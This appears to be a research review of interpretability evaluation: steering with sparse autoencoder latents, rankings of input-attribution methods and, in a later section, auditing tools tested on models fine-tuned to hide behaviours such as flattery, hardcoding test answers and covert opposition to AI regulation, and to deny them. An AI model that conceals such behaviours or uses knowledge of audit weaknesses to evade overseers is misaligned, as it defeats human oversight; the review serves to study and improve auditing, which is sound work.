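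Wang and colleagues then looked only at the latents that steer best. To find them, they amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence, −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. They kept the latents that caused unusually large changes in either direction. Among these latents, τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

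They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective latents. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the interpretability score described the whole SAE, not the selected latents. An SAE could have mostly uninterpretable latents and a few that are both interpretable and effective. Scoring the selected latents for interpretability would test the claim more directly. The practical conclusion still holds for someone choosing an SAE, since the published whole-SAE scores would not have helped them find the best one for steering.

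### How much better selection of latents helps

The poor steering results on AxBench could mean that SAEs lack good directions for steering, or that people choose the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues for the second explanation. People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which doesn't show what the latent does to the output. In one example, steering with a latent that fires on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with a latent that promotes "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair.

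Their *output score* measures this effect in one pass through the model. They first compare the latent's decoder direction with the model's output weights to get the 20 tokens that it should promote most. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of these tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, its support is

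P = (1 − r/V) × p,

and the output score is the increase in P caused by the amplification. High output scores rarely occurred in latents whose promoted tokens matched the tokens that activated them. They were also more common in later layers.

The table gives steering scores on Gemma-2-9B. The first two SAE rows use every latent, and the third uses only those with an output score of at least 0.1. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

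| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe their result as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. At layer 31, however, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared in the rerun before they filtered anything. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. If so, the rerun might also have raised the scores of ReFT-r1 and LoRA, and the new SAE scores can't safely be compared with the old baseline scores. Filtering raised the score substantially at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546)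 and modestly at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470).

The filter also removes concepts from the SAE's average. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so a concept drops out if its latent fails the filter, but the baseline averages still include it. A user who wants to steer towards a missing concept learns only that its paired latent won't work. Rerunning the baselines on the remaining concepts would make the comparison fair, as would looking for another latent for each missing concept and counting the failures as zeros.

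Jørgensen and Hansen took a more supervised approach, using people's tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to find latents whose firing predicts a tag. They then dropped latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. With the strength tuned separately for each pair, the SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA result but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model had already been trained to follow instructions. However, their method needs labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of using an SAE, and keeping the 50 best pairs again favours concepts that the SAE handles well.

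Wang and colleagues compared their selection method with the output score on the same SAEs. They report an average improvement of 52.52%, but this figure is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Relative to the output score's results, the improvement was 41% on Gemma-2-2B, 37% on Qwen-2.5-3B and 13% on Gemma-2-9B, or 30% on average.

Their results also show that the best SAE architecture can depend on how one selects the latents. These are the steering scores for Gemma-2-9B, with ranks added in brackets:

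| Architecture | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.161 (2) | 0.369 (2) | 0.353 (2) |
| Gated | 0.122 (4) | 0.389 (1) | 0.143 (5) |
| JumpReLU | 0.113 (5) | 0.157 (5) | 0.258 (4) |
| ReLU | 0.140 (3) | 0.177 (4) | 0.393 (1) |
| TopK | 0.174 (1) | 0.187 (3) | 0.300 (3) |

Gated SAEs rank first with one method of selecting latents and last with the other, and the two rankings correlate at −0.3. Five architectures are too few for a reliable correlation, and some of the changes in rank may be noise. But the Gated score differs by a factor of 2.7 between the two methods, on the same task and with the same SAEs and language model. A benchmark that uses only one selection method partly measures how well each architecture suits that method.

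Choosing several latents raises a similar problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering, whichever ranking method was used. Past a certain number, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the helpful ones.

### Whether a downstream task is a fair standard

Nearly all of these comparisons start with a known concept. Probes, difference in means and ReFT-r1 need labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. AxBench even takes its concepts from such a list, so they had already been found with an SAE before the comparison began. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised methods need the concept in advance and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

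Kantamneni and colleagues describe two such discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that fires on punctuation separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent's predictions differed from many of the labels, and a vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

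They then showed that a logistic regression probe could have led them to both problems. For the punctuation, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation marks. This weakens the case for SAEs, but they did these checks after the SAE had shown them what to look for. The single SAE latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. Wrong labels affect a probe's training but not an SAE's. A fairer test would give people a dataset or model with problems they don't know about, as studies of tools for finding hidden behaviours do.

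Another objection is that a downstream task is a narrow proxy. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is "still a proxy metric" for an SAE's usefulness, and that even a model's true features might help only a little. If a concept lies along one direction, logistic regression will find that direction given enough labelled data, so a perfect SAE could at best perform equally well. Scoring below logistic regression therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the wrong features.

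This objection matters when people treat the result as evidence about how well SAEs explain a model in general. The task then needs the same checks as any other score, including the perfect-answer check. The objection doesn't apply to someone who only wants a classifier, because doing well on the task is then the goal.

Researchers could compare the perfect SAE that Chanin built for SynthSAEBench with logistic regression on the same scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data that Kantamneni and colleagues used. If the perfect SAE clearly did better, the failure of trained SAEs in these conditions would count as evidence against their features. If it only matched logistic regression, the probing results would still be useful to people building classifiers but would be little evidence of whether SAEs had found the right features.

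## Input attribution with planted cues and with natural data

Researchers rank input attribution methods in two main ways. They plant a cue that the model must use and check whether a method finds it, or they remove words from ordinary text and measure how much the output changes. With planted cues, the best method depends on the model and the kind of cue. Few studies compare rankings from planted cues with rankings from natural text, and the closest comparisons also change the model or the score.

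### How the methods score a word

Let f be the model's output for its predicted answer and xᵢ the embedding of word i. The *gradient norm*, ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's embedding. *Gradient times input*, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures the response to scaling the embedding up slightly. Both can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the word matters. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over m points between a blank input b and the real input x:

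(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at b + (k/m)(x − b) for k = 1, …, m.

The user has to choose the blank input, which might be all zeros or a mask token repeated at every position.

*Occlusion*, also called erasure, deletes one word and records the change in the model's output, f(x) − f(x without word i). Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for random subsets of words, but it weights the subsets so that each coefficient approximates a word's Shapley value. This value is the word's average contribution over all combinations of the other words. Attention-based scores use the weights with which attention heads combine positions, and attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers. An attention weight shows how much one position draws on another, but not whether that information affects the output.

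### Planted cues of one and two tokens

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in each of their three datasets. The simplest is a single token, "#0" or "#1", that gives the label. With a token-in-context cue, these tokens give the label only if another special token is also present. With an ordered pair, both tokens appear and the first one gives the label. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted lone cue tokens into other examples without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative by itself.

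They scored each method by precision, the share of the cue's tokens that the method ranks in its top one or two, depending on the cue. The table gives averages of their results over the three datasets for BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older recurrent network).

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
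| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown token | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gradient norm ranks last on the LSTM for every kind of cue, but first or joint first on BERT. The ranking also depends on the kind of cue. On the LSTM, LIME beats gradient times input on context cues but loses to it on ordered pairs. On BERT, LIME and the gradient norm are indistinguishable on single-token cues, but the gradient norm leads by at least 0.2 on both two-token cues.

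A precision near 0.5 on a two-token cue often means the method finds one token and misses the other. For context cues in the toxic-comment dataset, someone using the gradient norm on the LSTM would have to read down the ranking to the 26th token, on average, to see both. Each result comes from one training run, so the small gaps in the table may not be reliable.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the gradient norm works on BERT, but not why gradient times input fails. A more likely reason for the failure is that BERT normalises each embedding before its first layer, so scaling an embedding barely changes the output. Gradient times input measures the effect of that scaling. Integrated gradients from zeros also uses only scaled copies of the input, which would explain why its precision exactly matched that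 of gradient times input in all nine BERT experiments. This assumes that the gradients are taken with respect to the vectors entering the normalisation step.

### How two interacting tokens can change the winner

A small example shows how the number of tokens in a cue can decide which method wins. Let c and d be cue tokens and w an ordinary word, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if removed. The model predicts "positive" when its output exceeds 0.8. With a one-token cue, the output is min(1, 2c) + 0.6w. With a two-token cue, it is cd + 0.6w. In both cases the cue is enough for a positive prediction and the ordinary word is not. These are the scores when all the words are present:

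| Method | One-token cue: c | w | Two-token cue: c | d | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Gradient times input misses the one-token cue because the output is flat around c = 1. Integrated gradients finds it because the output rises between c = 0 and c = 0.5. With the two-token cue, the gradient for c equals d, which is 1 at the real input but averages 0.5 along the path. Integrated gradients therefore splits the joint effect between the two tokens and ranks each below the ordinary word. Its precision is 0.5, compared with 1 for gradient times input.

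The split isn't an error, since the scores from integrated gradients add up to the full output of 1.6. Gradient times input counts the interaction twice, so its scores add up to 2.6. Still, the split would mislead someone looking for the cue. Occlusion does well on both cues, but it would give c and d a score of zero if either token alone were enough, as in min(1, c + d) + 0.6w.

### Making sure the model uses the cue

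*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* distinguishes features that determine the label from features that influence the model's prediction. A planted cue determines the label by design, but it is only ground truth for what the model uses if the model can't succeed without it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) reassigned labels to make models rely on a planted cue. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no classifier can exceed an expected accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 the original content is useless for predicting the new label, so a model with 95% accuracy must rely on the cue almost entirely. A good attribution method should then put nearly all of its attribution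 on the changed region.

Researchers trained 100 image classifiers to separate similar bird species, with planted cues such as a watermark or a blurred patch. Among the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy, no attribution method consistently came close to full attribution. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the changed region covered 40% of the image. Methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence, although the absence was equally good evidence for the other class.

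Zhou and colleagues changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of a review predicted the label. Across 11 training runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so a single run could have made attention look excellent or useless.

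### Removing words from natural text

Natural text has no planted answer, so researchers usually score a method by removing words. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after removing all the other words. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing words one after another has the same weakness as occlusion when either of two words is enough for the prediction.

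Removal also produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the missing word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered text was out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b model on film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if it was less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The columns below show which method chose the tokens to replace.

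| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewrite by a small language model | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The deletion row suggests how removing tokens can change the ranking of methods. Deleting the tokens KernelSHAP selected produced strange text four times as often as deleting those the gradient norm selected, so KernelSHAP could score well on a deletion test because its deletions break sentences. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report that rankings were consistent across rewriting models but differed significantly when they deleted or masked tokens instead.

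On a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, no replacement moved more than 2.3% of sentences out of distribution. Fine-tuning may make a model less sensitive to damaged text. It may also make the model's likelihoods a poor test of whether text is natural, because the model is trained to produce labels rather than sentences.

Some researchers retrain the model on the altered data so that such data is no longer unfamiliar to it. However, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates on images that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class, and a retrained model can learn to use that shape.

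Even without these problems, how input features are removed partly determines which method ranks first. The *infidelity* score measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of random perturbations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, for a fixed distribution of perturbations, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. A method that produces attributions close to this solution will rank well under those perturbations but may not under others.

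### Where planted cues and natural text agree

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked methods by how much text a rewriting model must change to flip the prediction. They masked the 10% of tokens that each method scored highest, had the rewriting model fill the gaps, and masked another 10% at a time until the prediction flipped or they reached 50%. On film reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma, the gradient norm needed about 33% and erasure 36%. Gradient times input needed 41%, KernelSHAP 44%, random choice 45% and integrated gradients 46%.

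This order partly matches the BERT results on planted cues, where the gradient norm also ranked first and integrated gradients from zeros did poorly. The match is encouraging because the two studies used different models and scores, though they shared the same two film-review datasets. But LIME did well on BERT, while KernelSHAP, a similar method, did no better than chance on Gemma. The number of random samples could explain this difference, since LIME improved considerably on planted cues when Bastings and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 1,000.

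A test with a planted cue gives a similar result on larger generative models. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters a prompt with worked examples of a rule. Nearly all the examples fitted two rules, such as "add two letters" and "double the number of letters", and one decisive example ruled out one of them. A good method should rank the decisive example among the top two, because that example identifies the rule only in combination with another.

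Erasure generally did best. Ye and colleagues consider this unsurprising because they designed the task to be unsolvable once the decisive example is removed. The gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. No method was reliable across tasks and models, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models.

The gradient norm therefore beat integrated gradients in two tests with planted cues and one with natural data. All three used zeros as the blank input for integrated gradients, but Bastings and colleagues got better results on BERT with a mask token, so the gradient norm's lead may partly reflect a poor choice of blank. The lead also may not hold in practical use. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose the tokens from which it builds steering vectors, reports that integrated gradients was the most reliable gradient method it tried.

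### Direct comparisons of the two rankings

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested methods that score pairs of tokens. They trained small networks to recognise strings of correctly nested brackets, where the grammar determines which brackets belong together. They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a transformer fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and treated each word and its grammatical parent as a correct pair. They scored each method by the average relative rank it gave the correct pair, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

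*Group ablation* removes both tokens in a pair and measures the change in output. SII and STII extend Shapley values to pairs. Each method can replace removed tokens with zeros or with tokens sampled together from a set of texts.

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, sampled | English, zeros | English, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| SII | 0.555 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.696 |
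| STII | 0.583 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.658 |

For all three methods, sampled tokens score higher than zeros as replacements on brackets but lower on English, so someone who chose the replacement using the synthetic task would have chosen the worse one for English. The two tasks use the same scoring formula but differ in the model and in the reliability of the answer key. The bracket networks had to learn the grammar to reach perfect accuracy, whereas RoBERTa may judge sentences without relying much on grammatical parents. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge this and say it would be premature to conclude that synthetic tasks can't predict results on natural ones.

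Recent evaluations on generative models mostly rely on removal alone. For example, *Jacobian Scopes* by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient methods on six language models by ablating tokens in two text datasets. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) is an exception, scoring ten methods on both constructed and existing text. Its 2,000 constructed passages each join part of a story to a science text that answers a question. The score on these passages is the attribution on relevant tokens in the science text minus the attribution on the story.

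For existing text, they used two removal scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that blank out parts of each token's embedding according to its attribution score. The table gives rank correlations between results on the constructed text and on the existing text for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It leaves out their own method, HETA, which came first everywhere.

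| Score on existing text | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | 0.13 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Soft-NS | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.52 |

These low correlations are only weak evidence that constructed text gives misleading results. With nine methods, none of the correlations is clearly different from zero. The two removal scores also correlate at only 0.09 with each other on TellMeWhy, a set of questions about stories, even though the text, model and methods are the same. The change of score, rather than the change of text, could therefore explain the low correlations.

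The scores are also doubtful. Pramanik and colleagues define the constructed-text score so that it can't exceed 1, but report values up to 5.10. The answer key identifies text that contains the answer, but doesn't show that the model used it, since a model could know from training where photosynthesis happens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that Soft-NC and Soft-NS can favour a method just because its average attribution is higher or lower, which changes how much of the text is kept. It proposes a correction that makes every method keep the same expected amount of text.

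Even a perfect metric might rank attribution methods differently on text with planted cues and on natural text, because evidence in natural text is often spread over many words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that every method except its own degraded sharply on film-review sentiment, where many tokens contribute. A task with a one-token cue is more like factual recall, where a few tokens usually determine the answer.

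The models that Bastings and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner comparison, because each learned from both planted and unmodified examples. Researchers could rank the methods by precision and by comprehensiveness on the planted examples, then by comprehensiveness alone on the unmodified ones. Any difference between the two rankings on the planted examples would come from the choice of metric, while any difference between the two comprehensiveness rankings would come from the text, since the model would be the same.

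## Rankings of tools for finding hidden behaviours

Researchers can test auditing tools by fine-tuning a language model to have a secret or a bad habit and to deny it. They then rank the tools by how often each one helps an investigator find the hidden behaviour. The ranking depends on how they trained the behaviour. A tool that produces good evidence when tested alone also often fails to help an investigator.

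Researchers at Anthropic introduced this setup in 2025 as a blind auditing game, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective and three found it. A team can't play again once it knows the objective, so later studies use language models as investigators and repeat each investigation many times.

### The models and tools in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others depend on context. A model with "contextual optimism", for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

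They trained each behaviour in two ways. The *transcript-trained* models learned from 3,000 conversations designed to show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The *document-trained* models learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4.

At this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained both groups again to conceal their behaviours. One method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and produced models that confessed less often. The 14 behaviours, two ways of training them and two ways of training concealment give 56 models.

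The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the target model, and it usually gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The investigator ran 16 times on every model with each of the 13 tool configurations.

Black-box tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs. *Prefilling* forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, *user sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. Some black-box tools also have a *scaffolded* version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 prompts and the agent receives all the target model's replies at once. White-box tools read or change activations. They include SAEs, steering vectors, the *logit lens*, which turns a middle layer's activations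 into predictions of the next token, and *activation oracles*, which describe activations in words.

### How the training method changes the ranking

Scaffolded black-box tools did best overall. In early results, before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in the KTO data, scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in more than 50% of runs, compared with about 37% for chat alone. White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with SFT concealment.

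The hardest targets were the transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. On these, the agent often did worse with tools that had helped on easier models than with chat alone. This ranking reversal means that someone who tested only on the easiest models would choose tools that can make a harder audit less successful.

One of the easiest models subtly opposes AI regulation. The table shows how often the agent identified this behaviour with different tools.

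| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 0 |
| SAE | 3 |
| Steering vector derived from prefilling | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |

Sheshadri and colleagues present the SAE result as a case where the tool made the difference, but three successes against none could easily be chance (two-sided exact test, p = 0.23). The activation oracle's improvement over chat is far too large to be chance, although this model was also one of the 12 the researchers used to tune their tools. Across all the document-trained models with SFT concealment, the oracle beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. That comparison used 224 runs, but the effective sample size for predicting how a tool will do on a new behaviour is closer to 14.

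An average success rate also doesn't show which behaviours a tool finds. One of the extra tools gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds many long conversations with a model. With them, the agent's overall success rate was about the same as with chat alone, but it found different behaviours, particularly ones that develop over several turns. Someone with time for two tools might therefore do better with chat and Petri than with two higher-ranked tools that find the same behaviours.

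The corrected error affected about 11% of the KTO training pairs, in which the target text was a user's message instead of the model's reply. As a result, some models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. User sampling depends on how a model writes user messages, so the error could have changed that tool's score more than others. Only KTO models had the problem, so any such change would have looked like an effect of better concealment.

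### How the kind of secret changes the ranking

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compares similar tools on models with three kinds of secret. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The second kind follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The third kind gives advice that assumes the user is a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

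In the first version of the study, prefilling and user sampling revealed the Base64 instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. On Taboo, the logit lens and SAEs did better. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English secret word. Prefilling improved when they asked for the word in another language. A one-word secret also suits the logit lens, which outputs a list of tokens. The auditor, a small language model, knew it was looking for a secret word, so it only had to pick one from the list.

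In a revised version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues mixed a large amount of unrelated chat into the training data, and prefilling then did best in all three settings. They explain that the original Taboo models were trained without such data, which made the white-box tools unrealistically effective. Other details may also have changed between the versions, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the secret was of the same kind in both, so the white-box tools' earlier lead probably came from how the researchers trained the models.

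### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

AuditBench also scores each tool without the agent, in two ways. In one, a language model reads the tool's output once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge is told the behaviour and decides whether each piece of output points towards it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with good scores on these tests often did not improve the agent's success rate. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and propose three explanations for it.

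Agents may underuse a tool. They typically called user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use it often. With prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Agents may also fail to tell useful evidence from noise. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Similarly, agents relied too heavily on Petri's transcripts and missed behaviours that they would normally have found by chatting with the model.

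Finally, an agent may see good evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers.

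A rough calculation shows how these problems can reverse a ranking. Suppose tool A can surface evidence of 90% of behaviours and tool B of only 60%. The agent uses A enough half of the time, notices the evidence in 60% of those cases, and draws the right conclusion in 70% of the cases where it notices. Its success rate with A is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 19%. If the corresponding figures for B are 90%, 90% and 80%, its success rate with B is about 39%. This calculation leaves out the time a bad tool takes away from chatting, which would explain how an agent can do worse with a tool than without one.

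The success of scaffolding supports the first explanation, because scaffolding gives the agent varied inputs that it doesn't have to invent. But a scaffolded tool can also return 100 replies in one call, and only the agent's own writing counts towards its 25,000-token limit, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more replies. Giving the agent the same number of replies to prompts it had written itself would separate the two effects.

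Differences between the tests may also explain part of the gap. When Sheshadri and colleagues scored prefilling alone, they used 50 prompts and openings designed to elicit confessions, whereas the agent had to write its own. They scored the SAE tool alone on the single prompt "What is your goal?", but gave the agent features from 50 prompts, so it had far more material to search. A tool's standalone score therefore depends partly on the inputs the researchers chose. The judge also has an easier task than the agent, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing an unknown one.

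The gap also depends on the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve, and a better agent could change the order of the tools. For example, an agent would gain less from scaffolding if it could write good prefills without help, and more from SAEs if it could search long lists of features. The AuditBench ranking therefore applies to these tools when Claude Haiku 4.5 uses them, and a team with a stronger agent would need to rerun the comparison.

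### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Agents can make good use of a white-box tool when its signal is strong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated

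δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original),

where hⱼ is the middle layer's activation at token position j. They averaged δⱼ over the texts for each of the first five positions. To interpret the averages, they converted them into tokens and also used them to steer the model.

The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. The difference for the baking model pointed to words such as "culinary", and steering with it made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

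Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two, as expected if the trace were a form of overfitting. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no detectable trace.

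The traces probably help some tools more than others, so they may change the ranking as well as make the audit easier. A white-box tool can pick up a subject that the model represents all the time, even on generic prompts, while an investigator who only chats may never raise that subject. Some black-box tools may benefit too. On AuditBench, text completion works particularly well on models trained on plain documents. User sampling revealed contextual optimism because the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. A model that acquired the same behaviour in ordinary training might not produce such messages.

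Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the training data substantially reduced the traces. Even one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data made a clear difference. With equal parts, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means the agent identified only the general subject. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns what it is supposed to.

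This might explain part of AuditBench's results. The transcript-trained models' data was half relevant conversation and half ordinary conversation, while Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixture for the 40,000 documents. White-box tools may work better on the document-trained models because those models' training data was narrower, not because it consisted of documents. Retraining the document-trained models with 40,000 unrelated documents added would test this.

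Llama 3.2 1B lost its detectable traces at the lowest level of mixing, but it also learned the false facts less well. A tool may fail on such a model because there is less to find, so researchers need to check that mixing has not weakened the behaviour before they compare rankings. Minder and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave other artifacts that they did not detect.

Another option is to audit models whose secrets nobody planted for the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models and tries prefilling, text completion and steering, among other techniques. Running the same tools on these models and on AuditBench would show whether the tools' ranking holds without deliberate planting, but only for withheld knowledge. A tool that uncovers facts a model refuses to state might not detect flattery or a hidden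 loyalty.

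## Methods tuned to public benchmarks and testbeds

A method can lead a ranking because it fits the test unusually well, then lose its lead elsewhere. This is called overfitting, and it can happen without cheating. It can arise in three ways, and researchers can look for each by changing a different part of the test.

| How the fit arises | What to change | What overfitting would look like |
|---|---|---|
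| Researchers pick the best of many variants on one test set | The test examples | Leads shrink, especially for the methods with the most variants |
| A design suits an unusual property of the testbed | That property | The lead survives new examples from the testbed but shrinks when the property changes |
| A whole field develops methods on the same few tasks and models | The task or the model | Many methods lose their advantage at once, even with new test examples for the old tasks |

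### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a researcher tries m equally good variants of an SAE and scores each one once. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the average by σ × E(m), where

E(m) = ∫ x · m Φ(x)^(m−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The table applies the formula to two SAEBench scores, using the noise that Chanin measured by rescoring a single SAE.

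| Variants tried | E(m) | False gain in TPP, N = 50 (σ = 0.021) | False gain in sae-probes, k = 5 (σ = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

With 20 variants, the false gain in TPP is about 0.04. The SAE that Chanin rescored had a mean TPP of 0.094, so a researcher could report an improvement of about 40% without having improved anything. Chance differences in training between real variants would make the false gain larger.

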